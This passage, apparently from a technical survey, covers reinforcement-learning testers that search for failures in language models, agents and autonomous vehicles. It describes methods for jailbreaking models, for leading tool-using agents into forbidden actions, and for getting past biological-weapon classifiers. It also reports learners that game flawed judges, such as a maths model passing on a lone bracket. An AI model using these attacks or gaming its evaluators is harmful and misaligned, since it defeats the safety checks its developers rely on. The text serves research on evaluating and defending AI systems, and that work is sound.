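The approach goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), in which Perez, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned one language model to write questions that drew offensive replies from another. A classifier scored the replies, and a KL penalty kept the tester close to its original version. In *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (2026), Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues count this among the first uses of reinforcement learning to automate such testing. Most later studies also fine-tuned a language model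 as the tester, usually with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the tester.

### Turning scores into updates

The algorithm updates the tester using each prompt's *advantage*, which is how much better the prompt scored than expected, because the raw score is a poor guide to how much the tester should change. A success is much stronger evidence that a prompt is good when nearly every other prompt for that goal fails than when nearly every one works. PPO normally trains a second network to predict the expected score, and that network uses a lot of memory when the tester is a language model.

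Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a more recent algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek, does without the second network. It compares each prompt with the others that the tester wrote for the same goal:

advantage of prompt i = (score of i − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the judge gives four prompts the scores 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the population standard deviation is 0.433. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73 for the successful prompt and −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58 for each of the others. The algorithm then raises the probability of every token in the first prompt and lowers the probability of the tokens in the other three. The changes are proportional to these numbers, within a limit on their size.

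| Scores | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

A lone success counts three times as much as each of three successes. The third row shows a drawback of dividing by the standard deviation. This removes the scale of the scores, so a prompt that scored 0.3 among three that scored 0.1 has the same effect as a clear success among three clear failures. If the judge's scores vary randomly by a tenth or two, the tester learns as much from that noise as from real differences. In the last row, no prompt did better than the others, so the tester learns nothing about that goal.

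### What replaces the probability model

The language-model objective has its own counterpart to the disturbance probabilities of adaptive stress testing. Splitting the KL penalty in two makes it visible:

−β × KL(π ‖ π₀) = β × E[ log π₀(x | g) ] + β × H(π)

H(π) is the entropy of the tester's output, which measures how varied its prompts are. The first term is a log-likelihood, as in the aircraft tests, but the original language model replaces the model of pilots. Dividing the whole objective by β makes the two cases more alike, because the tester then earns J/β plus the log-likelihood of the prompt, and 1/β plays the same role as the fixed bonus R_E for reaching a failure.

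This bonus can also be too small. If training maximised the objective exactly, the tester would write each prompt with a probability proportional to π₀(x | g) × e^(J/β), where J is the prompt's average score. For example, a harmless prompt might have a log-likelihood of −60 and score 0, while a prompt that always causes a failure has a log-likelihood of −75 and scores 1. With β = 0.1, the exponents are −60 and −75 + 10 = −65, so the tester would write the harmless prompt about 150 times as often as the other. With β = 0.05, they are −60 and −75 + 20 = −55, so it would write the failure-causing prompt about 150 times as often. When a trained tester finds few failures, the reason may therefore be a high β rather than a safe model.

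The aircraft search had nothing like the entropy term and returned the best runs it found. In the exact solution, two prompts that work equally well have the same relative frequencies as in the original model, so the tester should keep producing both. Trained testers tend to produce a much narrower range of prompts, because real algorithms only approximate the exact solution.

The larger difference is that radar records show how pilots fly, whereas the original language model's probabilities measure how closely a prompt resembles the text in its training data, given the tester's instructions. A sentence from an encyclopaedia is very ordinary text, but hardly anyone would send it to a bank's assistant, and a strange-looking prompt may become common after somebody posts it on a forum. The most ordinary-looking failing prompt is therefore not necessarily the one users are most likely to send.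 Estimating that likelihood would require records of real user prompts.

In *ASTPrompter* (2024), Hardy, Liu and colleagues tried to bring back the likelihood term by treating the search for toxic output as adaptive stress testing. They rewarded the tester for prompts that lead to toxic text and to which the system under test assigns a high probability. This favours remarks that might come up in conversation over contrived ones. But the probabilities still come from a language model, so the method finds failures that are likely as text and doesn't measure how often they occur among a product's users.

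### Investigator agents

Li and colleagues call their testers *investigators*. They weight the two parts of the KL penalty separately, one for variety and the other for *fluency*. Fluency is how closely the output resembles ordinary text, measured using the system under test. When the weights are equal, the objective reduces to the usual KL penalty.

The simpler task is to make a model produce an exact string. The reward is log p(y | x), the log-probability that the system under test assigns to the string y after the prompt x, so no judge is needed. Much like a miss distance, this reward measures how close the tester is to causing a failure, and it rises long before the model produces the string. But the tester needs access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

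Running a model on a prompt is much easier than finding a prompt that produces a given answer, so Li and colleagues first trained the investigator on data made by running the model. They recorded how Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, continued each of a million passages of web text, and the investigator learned to predict the passage from the continuation. After this stage, it wrote prompts on the right topic, but they seldom produced the exact text wanted.

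The next stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO). The investigator writes several prompts for one string, the program compares them in pairs, and training makes the better prompt of each pair more likely relative to the worse one. DPO needs no advantages, but it approximately maximises the same objective of reward minus KL penalty. On 4,096 test strings, DPO improved the average log-probability score from −1.23 to −0.92. It also cut the measured entropy of the prompts by more than half, partly because the investigator learned to ask the other model to repeat the string, a correct but uninteresting solution. Further rounds penalised prompts like those from earlier rounds.

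Most unwanted behaviours have no exact wording. For these, Li and colleagues wrote a *rubric*, which is a question about the answer, such as whether it supports a given misconception. A judge model then estimated the probability that an answer satisfied the rubric. They trained one model to write an answer that satisfies the rubric and another to find a prompt that produces that answer. Using the judge's score directly to search for prompts worked much worse.

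The contribution of DPO varied a lot from task to task. The success rates below are for the best of 25 prompts per goal.

| Goal | After the head start | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark | 42% | 98% |
| 3,600 common misconceptions | 81.7% | 83.7% |
| 3,804 descriptions of disordered behaviour | 75.5% | 80.6% |

Elsewhere Li and colleagues report a 100% success rate for the harmful requests, a difference of one request. The extra rounds for variety brought the success rate for misconceptions to 85.2%. Reinforcement helped greatly with requests that the model's developers had trained it to refuse, but it added little for misconceptions, where almost all of the success came from learning to predict prompts from the model's responses.

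A best-of-25 rate is also much higher than the rate for a single prompt. If each prompt for a goal had an independent 17% chance of working, at least one of 25 would succeed 99% of the time. The best-of-25 rate is a reasonable measure of whether a failure can be reached at all, but a much weaker measure of how reliably any one prompt works.

The starting text also affected how well the attacks worked on other models. For the harmful requests, the head start used WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Li and colleagues worried that it might contain attacks written by people, so they repeated the training with UltraChat, which is entirely synthetic. The success rate against Llama-3.1 8B stayed at 100%. But when they tried the resulting prompts on models the investigator had not trained against, success fell from 26% to 0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 28% to 0% for one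 setup of GPT-4o. With 50 requests, 26% is only 13 successes, but the drop to zero in both cases suggests that much of the apparent ability to generalise came from the real conversations.

### Failures that a program can check

A judge that reads text can be wrong, but when the system under test is an *agent*, a model that can use tools such as email or a bank account, some failures leave a record that a program can check. *David vs. Goliath* (Nellessen and Kachman, 2026) uses such checks to train a tester called Slingshot. Slingshot is a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with no tools of its own. It talks to an assistant based on the larger Qwen2.5-32B, which works in a simulated office with email, banking, travel and messaging tools. The assistant fails if it carries out a specified tool call that it should refuse, with the correct details, or gives away a specified piece of sensitive data.

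When Nellessen and Kachman wrote the tasks, they decided which calls would count as wrong, and the check only tests whether the call happened.

Their reward is:

R = (success + coherence) × refusal penalty × quitting penalty × gibberish penalty

Success is 1 or 0. Coherence is a judge model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how sensible the attempt was, whether or not it succeeded. This score gives the tester something to learn from while successes are rare. The refusal penalty halves the total if the assistant refused at any point, the quitting penalty multiplies it by 0.4 if the assistant ended the conversation, and the gibberish penalty multiplies it by as little as 0.1.

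This reward has the same weakness as a small bonus in adaptive stress testing. A perfectly coherent attempt that fails without an explicit refusal earns 1 point. An attempt that succeeds after one refusal and gets 0.6 for coherence earns 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8. The failed attempt scores higher, even though a program has confirmed that the other succeeded. This evidently did not seriously harm training. When Nellessen and Kachman removed the coherence score, the final success rate fell from 67.0% to 58.5%, so the score helped, but training on the verified outcome alone still achieved most of the original success rate.

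Nellessen and Kachman trained Slingshot on 70 tasks and tested it on 41 others. It succeeded in 67.0% of its attempts, compared with 1.7% for the same small model when it was told to attack but not trained to. Ten attempts solved 80.4% of the tasks, but they would have solved almost all of them if every task had a 67% chance of success per attempt. Slingshot had therefore learned to succeed nearly every time on some tasks and almost never on others.

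The 1.7% is low partly because Nellessen and Kachman ran the untrained model 100 times on each task and kept for testing only those where it succeeded in at most 6% of attempts. A comparison on all 575 tasks in their collection would probably show a smaller gap. Results on other assistants that played no part in the selection or training give a better idea of what the training added.

| System under test | Untrained, goal stated plainly | Untrained, told to attack | Trained |
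|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (used in training) | 0.5% | 1.7% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 26.1% | 9.5% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.7% | 28.3% | 56.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | no result | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

Against Gemini, the untrained model did better when it stated the goal directly than when it was instructed to attack. Training added 15 points to that better score. Against the last three models, including GPT-5 Nano, the trained tester found fewer failures than the untrained one. It had learned a style of attack that suited one family of weaknesses, and it had nothing else to try when that style drew refusals.

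Allowing the tester several turns added little. A version limited to one message peaked at 73.1% on the test tasks during training, compared with 77.4% for a version allowed up to three turns. Both versions settled on short single messages, although Nellessen and Kachman had expected the tester to learn gradual persuasion.

### Which design choices matter

Mohammedalamen and colleagues varied the parts of one testing system to see which affected its success. Their tester is a small network that picks one of five rewriting operations at each step, and a helper model applies the operation to a prompt template. The program then inserts several harmful questions into the template and sends the resulting prompts to the system under test. Because the tester has only five actions, its search is more like the highway example than like Slingshot.

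The study compared PPO with a double deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. The two performed about equally well on all four small open models tested. In the highway experiments, by contrast, one of three algorithms did consistently better. Two algorithms on one task are too few to support a general rule. Other choices made a bigger difference in this study than the choice of algorithm.

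Mohammedalamen and colleagues used two rewards, both based on how similar an answer was to a reference answer from a model without safety training. To measure similarity, they converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The graded reward was the similarity itself, while the all-or-nothing reward was 1 if the similarity exceeded 0.7 and 0 otherwise.

| System under test | Unmodified questions | All-or-nothing reward | Graded reward |
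|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.8% | 32.4% | 36.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.0% | 31.4% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.3% | 63.1% | 46.4% |
| Tiny-aya | 38.8% | 59.2% | 49.4% |

Mohammedalamen and colleagues conclude that graded rewards and long episodes contribute most to success. Their results support this for the Llama models only, and even there the confidence intervals for the graded and all-or-nothing rewards overlap. For Qwen and Tiny-aya, the all-or-nothing reward did better by 10 to 17 points, and the intervals did not overlap. The evidence for graded rewards is stronger when a separate filter also screens the prompts and answers. Successes are rarer in that setting, and the graded reward did better in every combination of model and filter.

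The best episode length also depended on the model. Episodes of up to 50 steps worked better than 5 steps against the Llama models, 5 steps worked best against Qwen, and length hardly mattered for Tiny-aya. The number of training questions had the most consistent effect. Of the four sizes tested, 20 questions gave the best results on every model, better than the full set of 520, and 5 gave the worst. Doubling the number of rewriting operations to ten also worsened results, presumably because the tester had more options to try in the same number of steps.

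The absolute rates may be unreliable. An answer counted as a success if it was similar enough to the reference and contained no refusal words, but some of the reference answers may themselves be refusals. By this measure, Tiny-aya failed on 38.8% of the unmodified questions. The comparisons between designs are more useful, as long as the errors affect each design about equally.

### Whether the tester needs training

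Training a tester takes a lot of work, and a sufficiently capable model might find the same failures if simply asked to look for them. Slingshot's 1.7% baseline is weak evidence on this question because the untrained model was small. Better evidence comes from Anvil, a system in which Anthropic's model Claude searches for ways past the safeguards on other Claude models.

Anthropic compared the system with participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. The task was to get past the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Across eight questions and three generations of classifier, the system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks to months.

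According to a Chinese news article, 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), Anvil runs many separate Claude sessions in parallel, and each one adjusts its next message to the answers it has received. Anvil relies mainly on Claude's own reasoning, though researchers can supply starting strategies. It tends to succeed more often when the underlying Claude model is stronger, so a prompted tester can improve with each new model release without any training of its own.

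The tools around the model also matter. With a similar budget, Anvil completed 118 of 124 cybersecurity tasks, while Anthropic's best earlier automated system, which lacked tools for probing the classifier's scores, completed 75. Such a score is a form of miss distance, since it shows how close a failed attempt came to succeeding. Anvil uses the score to choose its next message, while a trained tester would use it to update its weights. Both get feedback before their first success.

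These results show that a strong model with no special training as a tester can beat skilled people. Anthropic compared Anvil only with people and an earlier automated system, so we don't know whether it would beat a model trained as a tester. A fair comparison would use the same goals and system under test, and would count the queries used in training. Slingshot needed an average of 1.3 attempts per solved task, against 52.3 for its untrained version, a difference of 51. If training had taken 50,000 conversations, Slingshot would have had to solve roughly 1,000 tasks to save as many attempts as training used. A developer who repeats a large test every week might reach that number quickly, but only if the trained tester stays effective as the system changes, and Slingshot's results on unfamiliar models are not encouraging.

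Anvil also missed some strategies that people used. Researchers had Claude sort samples of the human and automated attempts against the biological classifiers into 54 types of strategy. Of these, 30 appeared in both sets, 18 only in the human attempts, and 6 only in Anvil's. Anvil usually got better results from the shared types, but a developer who had replaced the people with Anvil would have missed a third of the 54 types.

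Access may determine which attacker model many testers use. When Anthropic left the normal safeguards on for the attacking Claude model, the safeguards blocked 97% of the test sessions, 85% of them at the first request. Anthropic can switch those safeguards off for its own staff. Outside researchers without such an exemption may get further with a small open model. Such a model does far less when only prompted, so it has more to gain from training.

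## Deciding what counts as a failure

A tester learns to produce whatever earns reward, so it learns to exploit any mistake in how its designers defined failure. Some definitions count failures that no system could have avoided, such as a pedestrian walking into a parked car. Some rewards let the tester score without causing a real failure, for instance by staying close to a robot without touching it. Some judges miss real failures, so the tester gets no reward for them and learns to produce something else.

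### Pedestrians who walk into cars

Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian for the collisions in two of their three crosswalk scenes. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found that the pedestrian also tended to be at fault in a similar simulation, and they tried two new rewards. One counts a collision as a failure only if the car broke certain rules of responsible driving. The other gives a larger reward for collisions that differ from earlier ones.

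The rules come from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of sensible driving under which no collisions would happen if everyone obeyed it. RSS sets a minimum safe distance along the road and another across it. When both distances are too short, the situation is dangerous, and each party must make a proper response, such as braking at a certain rate. For two road users moving in the same direction, the safe distance along the road is:

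d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + ρa)² / 2b − v₂² / 2B

Here *v₁* is the speed of the rear vehicle, *v₂* is the speed of the front vehicle, and *ρ* is the response time. The rear vehicle may accelerate at a rate of at most *a* during the response time and must then brake at a rate of at least *b*. The front vehicle can brake at a rate of at most *B*. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

Corso and colleagues set the response time ρ to zero because their simulated car reacts without delay, and the braking deceleration b to 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity. A pedestrian crossing at a right angle has no speed along the road, so a car travelling at 11.1 metres per second (about 25 miles per hour) needs a safe distance of 9 metres. With a response time of one second, it would need 22 metres. If a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead, the car is already too close under the 22-metre distance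 and must brake once its response time is over, but under the 9-metre distance it doesn't have to respond yet.

Both new rewards keep the three-part form of the original. In the table, f is the share of time steps in which the car's response was improper, and f_crit is a threshold the developer chooses. M(a | s) measures how unusual disturbance a is in state s, and α and β are constants (10,000 and 1,000 in the original reward).

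| Moment | Responsibility reward | Dissimilarity reward |
|---|---|---|
| The run ends in a failure | 0, if f > f_crit | (γ/μ) × [D(τ, τ₁) + … + D(τ, τ_μ)] |
| The run ends without one | −α − βf | −α − β × distance from car to pedestrian |
| Any earlier step | −M(a \| s) | −M(a \| s) |

The minus sign before βf looks like a misprint. Corso and colleagues wanted to steer the tester towards runs with more improper driving, which they expected to be closer to a collision. But with the original constants, a run with no improper driving scores −10,000, and one that is improper half the time scores −10,500. A plus sign would score the second run higher, as intended.

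They trained one tester with the original reward and one with the responsibility reward, then ran each 1,000 times with a single pedestrian. With the original reward, the car had behaved properly in most of the collisions. In a typical collision, the car slowed down and the pedestrian walked into its side as it passed. With the responsibility reward, every collision involved some improper driving, and in most of them the car behaved improperly for more than a quarter of the run.

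This shows that the reward changed the search as intended, but RSS supplied both the reward and the measure of success. In the example that Corso and colleagues describe, the car fails to stop for a pedestrian in front of it because of sensor errors that the tester chose. RSS checks whether the car braked when it should have, not whether its sensor readings gave it enough information to do so. An engineer still has to decide whether a real sensor could be that wrong.

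The dissimilarity reward compares the path τ of a new failure with the paths of the μ best failures found so far. To calculate the distance D between two paths, the program divides each path into the same number of segments, finds the centre of each segment, and averages the distances between matching centres. If three pairs of centres are 1, 2 and 3 metres apart, D is 2 metres. The constant γ weights this reward against the penalty for unusual disturbances.

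Corso and colleagues tested this reward on a scene with two cars in a row and two pedestrians crossing from opposite sides. A tree search returned 25 failures for each reward after the same number of iterations.

| Type of failure | Original reward | Dissimilarity reward |
|---|---|---|
| Car and pedestrian, caused by the car | 0 | 4 |
| Car and pedestrian, caused by the pedestrian | 25 | 15 |
| Car and car | 0 | 6 |

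In all 25 failures found with the original reward, the first car stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then came too close to it. Searching with the dissimilarity reward also found cases where the first car braked too little and where the second car followed too closely. This required no rule about fault, because those failures take different paths. The pedestrian still caused 15 of the 25 failures. D compares paths rather than causes, so it counts a pedestrian who walks into the stationary car from the left as very different from one who does so from the right. Combining the two rewards might help, but Corso and colleagues left that for later work.

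### Reward without a failure

A tester can also score well without causing the failure. In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) tested a mobile robot that delivers parts in a car factory. Its controller predicts where people will walk and steers around them. In two of the three versions, a laser scanner also stopped the robot when someone came within 1.25 or 2 metres.

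The tester was a simulated worker who could walk at up to 1.5 metres per second and turn by up to 90 degrees a second. Huck and colleagues excluded in advance any collision in which the worker walked into a stationary robot or into a moving one from behind. A collision earned 100 to 200 points, depending on the speeds. At any other step, the tester earned e^(−d) points if the robot was moving, where d was the distance between them in metres.

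The tester often collected the small rewards instead of causing a collision. It had the worker walk in front of the robot, trigger the emergency stop, step back so that the robot restarted, and repeat this until the 30-second limit. Suppose the simulator takes 20 steps a second and the worker spends half the episode one metre from the moving robot. Without discounting, those 300 steps earn 0.37 points each, or about 110 points in total. A slow collision earns little more than 100 points and ends the episode.

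Huck and colleagues first tried ending the episode when the worker stayed in the scanner zone for too long, which reduced the problem but didn't remove it. They then rewarded the tester only at the end of the episode, with the highest score it had reached. Under this reward, staying one metre away is worth 0.37 points however long it lasts. They saw no further reward hacking, and average running times fell by 19 to 61%. However, the tester gets no feedback during the episode, so it is harder to learn which steps helped.

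With the new reward, the tester caused more collisions than random walking in 24 of 27 comparisons, but it found few additional types. Huck and colleagues sorted collisions into eight or nine types, using criteria such as direction and speed. Over all nine combinations of starting position and scanner, the highest possible total was 78. The tester found 62, the version with the added-up reward found 61, and random walking found 59. Training did not make the search narrower than random walking, though the researchers had feared it would. Most of the extra collisions were of types that random walking also found.

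Rewarding a tester for closeness can also make it worse than random testing. In *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) trained a tester to control the car in front of TransFuser, a self-driving system. The tester earned 1/distance at each step and a million points for a collision. On two of three routes, it caused about twice as many collisions as random testing. On the third, a left turn, it learned to stay close to TransFuser's car but caused fewer collisions than random testing, since even a large collision reward has little effect on a tester that almost never receives it.

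### One detector or many questions

Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) encountered reward hacking with language models in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*. They first trained the small model Qwen3-8B as the tester on one kind of failure at a time, with detectors from the open-source tool garak as judges. The malware detector checks only whether the answer contains computer code, because whether code is malicious often depends on who runs it and why. The tester learned to write vague requests for a script for security purposes, which often produced enough code to earn the full reward. It also sometimes repeated an example attack when its instructions contained one.

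Padmakumar and colleagues' broader setup used 15 goals at once. For each goal, a larger model wrote five yes-or-no questions, which a judge model answered about each response. The larger model also suggested specific examples of each goal and ways to disguise the request, which produced about 36,000 different instructions for the tester. An attack earned 1 point if it succeeded and 0 if it failed, and output in the wrong format lost 0.2 points. The resulting attacks were more detailed, and they found no significant reward hacking.

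| Goals | Judge | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 15 training goals | model with written questions | 33.9% | 85% |
| Six unfamiliar goals | garak detectors | 20.9% | 29.4% |

The trained column shows results for the version that did best in validation. Another version reached 37.8% on the unfamiliar goals. The gain was far larger on the training goals, where the judge used the same kind of questions as in training. Some of that gain may come from learning to satisfy those questions, although the unfamiliar goals are also harder. It is also unclear what stopped the reward hacking, because the broader setup changed the goals, the instructions and the judge at the same time, and each result comes from a single training run.

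Training did not make the attacks more varied. The untrained model's successful attacks differed from each other slightly more, on average, than those of the best trained versions. Padmakumar and colleagues therefore added a reward for attacks unlike a reference set from the untrained model. In one setup, this increased both variety and success on unfamiliar goals, though the tester did slightly worse on the training goals. In the setup that had worked best without the added reward, training collapsed and the tester almost stopped succeeding. The researchers had weighted variety and success equally and lacked the computing power to try other weights.

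### Errors in the judge

Even a collision can be hard to detect reliably. Giamattei and colleagues repeated a study in which MORLOT, a reinforcement learning tester for self-driving cars, had beaten random testing. They found that the study had used the simulator's collision sensors for MORLOT but had relied on the calculated distance between objects for random testing, and that distance often stayed just above zero when objects touched. On a straight road, random testing found an average of 1.7 violations in four hours with the distance check and 6.2 with the sensors. MORLOT found 6.15, so its advantage had come entirely from the difference in collision checks.

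Judges of text can miss failures and can also count answers that aren't failures. Padmakumar and colleagues found that garak's malware detector missed code in PowerShell and some code in Python. It also counted answers that refused the request but supplied related code. Some goals had a success rate of zero because the tester's instructions had drifted from what the detector checked for. A developer who saw only the zero might take it as evidence of safety.

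*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives error rates for a panel of three automated evaluators, measured against human labels on 600 answers. The panel agreed with the labels 89.0% of the time. It raised a false alarm on 2.3% of the answers that were not failures and missed 23.6% of the real failures. If p is the true failure rate, the reported rate is:

0.764p + 0.023(1 − p)

| True failure rate | Reported rate | Reported failures that are real |
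|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.3% | none |
| 1% | 3.0% | 25% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 79% |
| 50% | 39.4% | 97% |

The same panel makes a very safe model look worse than it is and a weak model look better. Repeated attempts make a false alarm more likely. If the judge's errors are independent, 25 harmless answers have a 44% chance of producing at least one, so a model that never fails can still have a high best-of-25 attack success rate.

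*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes this happening with Best-of-N, an attack that sends up to 10,000 variations of one prompt. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after a correction for false alarms. The correction multiplies the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of reported successes that are real. For example, a reported rate of 90% and a precision of 30% give a corrected rate of 27%. The correction doesn't account for successful attacks that the judge missed.

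The study's title refers to the average accuracy of four judges, which was only slightly better than chance on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. Another judge had already marked every answer in the set as harmful, which removed most of the plain refusals that judges easily get right, so the result doesn't mean that judges are useless in general. But a trained tester is likely to produce many doubtful cases like these, because its judge rewards them.

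Judge errors can reverse a comparison between two models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an attack that succeeded 24% of the time against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to a rule-based judge. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

### Which errors a learner finds

A judge's error rate measured before training may understate its error rate later, because training favours the answers the judge gets wrong. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studied this with a model that solves maths problems, not a tester. Some of the language models that judged its answers would accept a lone curly bracket or the words "Thought process:" as correct.

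To predict which of these loopholes the model would exploit first, Lyu and colleagues multiplied how often it produced each pattern by how often the judge accepted that pattern. For example, with 256 answers per training step, a pattern that appears in 2% of answers and passes 60% of the time is rewarded about 3.1 times per step. One that appears in 0.5% of answers and passes 90% of the time is rewarded about 1.2 times. The model should exploit the more common pattern first, even though the judge accepts the other more often. The pattern with the highest product came first in all 12 of the main runs where the model exploited a loophole, while the pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only 6.

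The model almost never produced such patterns on its own, so Lyu and colleagues added them to its earlier training data. Without these additions, no loophole became common within 300 training steps. The experiment therefore shows which loophole training favors when the model can already produce several, but not how often a model finds one without this help.

Exploitation happened only on hard problems. Training used GRPO, so a false success had more weight when real successes were rare, and its weight was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones. A tester facing a safe model has a similar problem, because a false alarm from the judge may be the only success in its group. Judge errors could therefore distort training most when the system under test is hardest to break.

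Closing one loophole may not help for long. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that had previously been dominant. Another pattern replaced it, and exploitation first appeared only 10 training steps later in one run and 20 in the other.

### Remedies and their costs

Limiting what the tester controls can prevent many failures that the tested system could not have avoided. *AETHER* (2026) gives some evidence for this from ordinary driving tests without a trained tester. It compared recorded traffic, which cannot respond to the car under test, with simulated traffic that reacts. With recorded traffic, there were 200 vehicle collisions that were not the tested car's fault, and 98% of them were rear-end collisions. Reactive traffic reduced the not-at-fault collisions for all four driving systems but barely changed the number of at-fault collisions.

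But any limit can exclude real dangers. The worker in the factory simulation could not move faster than 1.5 metres per second, so the test never included anyone running across the robot's path. Fault conditions have the same drawback. Many of the collisions that Giamattei and colleagues found began when the tester drove its car into an obstacle and left its rear in TransFuser's lane. A rule against reckless testers would discard these runs, even though a self-driving car ought to stop for a vehicle blocking its lane. Developers should therefore publish their limits and fault conditions with the results, so that readers know which situations the search left out.

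A common precaution against judge errors is to train with one judge and measure success with another. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) did this, added a human check, and suggests combining several judges in the reward. If two judges each wrongly flag 10% of harmless answers and miss 20% of real failures, and their errors are independent, counting only the answers both flag cuts the false alarm rate to 1%. But it raises the share of missed failures to 36% and requires two judgements per answer.

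In practice, judges' errors are not independent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found behaviours on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. When all the other judges were wrong about an answer, one judge was right only 17% of the time. If its errors had been independent of theirs, its accuracy on those answers would have been close to its usual accuracy.

Human review catches some of these shared errors, but it is slow and expensive, and reviewers also need a definition of failure. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) counts partial successes as successes. Someone who counted only usable instructions would report lower failure rates from the same answers.

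Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, reduced the amount of human work by training a network on people's labels of dangerous traffic situations. At each step before the end, their tester earned:

(1 − σ²)βμ + σ²h

Here μ is the danger that the network predicts, σ² is its uncertainty, β is a weight, and h is a simple measure based on the distance to the car ahead. The reward relies on people's judgement where the network is confident and on h where it is not. Among the failures found in one of two highway scenes, the median share of time steps that broke the RSS rules rose from 21% to 32%. People only have to label the examples once, but the network adds its own errors, which a tester might exploit.

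A developer can measure false alarms by including harmless systems in the test. The tester attacks them as it would any other system, and any failure the judge reports for them is a false alarm. In the crosswalk test, the harmless system could be a parked car, which the original failure definition would count as failing whenever a pedestrian walked into it. For language models, a program that always gives the same refusal is too easy a control, because most judges recognise a refusal. A better control would discuss the forbidden topic at length without giving any harmful detail, but people would first have to confirm that its answers were harmless.

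Lyu and colleagues did a similar check on their program for recognising loopholes. It flagged none of 12,500 reference solutions to maths problems. By the 3/p rule, its false alarm rate on such solutions is probably below 0.024%. Testing a judge would also require training the tester against the harmless system, because old attacks would not reveal the errors that training finds. This could double the cost of the test, and it would measure only false alarms. To estimate how many real failures the judge misses, the developer would also need a system with known faults.

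## Learning when almost every attempt fails to find anything

A tester that attacks a harmless system can learn only from the judge's mistakes. A very safe system with a few real faults is almost as hard to learn from, because the tester rarely triggers those faults. This problem is called *sparse reward* because the reward is zero on almost every attempt, and it gets worse as the system becomes safer.

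GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the chance that all the attempts in a group of 16 fail is 0.999¹⁶, or about 98.4%. On average, it takes about 63 groups, or about 1,000 attempts, to get a group with a success.

| Success rate per attempt | Groups of 16 with no success | Groups of 64 | Groups of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 18.5% | 0.1% | almost none |
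| 1 in 100 | 85.1% | 52.6% | 7.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98.4% | 93.8% | 77.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.8% | 99.4% | 97.5% |

Larger groups contain a success more often, but only because they use more attempts. At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, one group of 256 attempts has a 23% chance of including at least one success, the same as sixteen groups of 16 combined.

These figures assume a perfect judge. If one answer in 1,000 were a real failure, the panel of evaluators in *AI Security Leaderboard* would reward about 30 harmless answers for each real one. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of unexpected behaviour in open models, reports that automated searches exploit gaps in a judge's instructions, especially when the behaviour is hard to elicit. Its first judge for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as a success.

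### Partial credit for near misses

The simplest remedy is a graded reward such as the miss distance, which distinguishes a near miss from a run in which nothing happened. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) points out that without a graded reward, the remaining signal can be worse than none. Every run that avoids failure gets the same fixed penalty, so rewards differ only in the likelihood term, which penalizes unlikely disturbances. A pedestrian who crosses normally is penalized less than one who darts towards the car, so the tester learns to make the pedestrian cross normally. If the car fails only under unlikely disturbances, the reward leads the tester away from them.

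A miss distance helps only if getting closer makes a failure easier to reach. In the transmission tests, the gear changes didn't indicate whether a failure was getting closer, and the simulated factory worker received more reward for staying near the robot than for colliding with it. A similar problem arises when a language model flatly refuses every request. A judge may give partial marks for a partly harmful answer, but these refusals all score zero.

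### Returning to promising moments

Koren and Kochenderfer wanted a search that needs no miss distance. They adapted Go-Explore, an algorithm that had set records on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player must complete several tasks before earning anything. Go-Explore keeps a store of places it has been, which it calls *cells*, and works like this:

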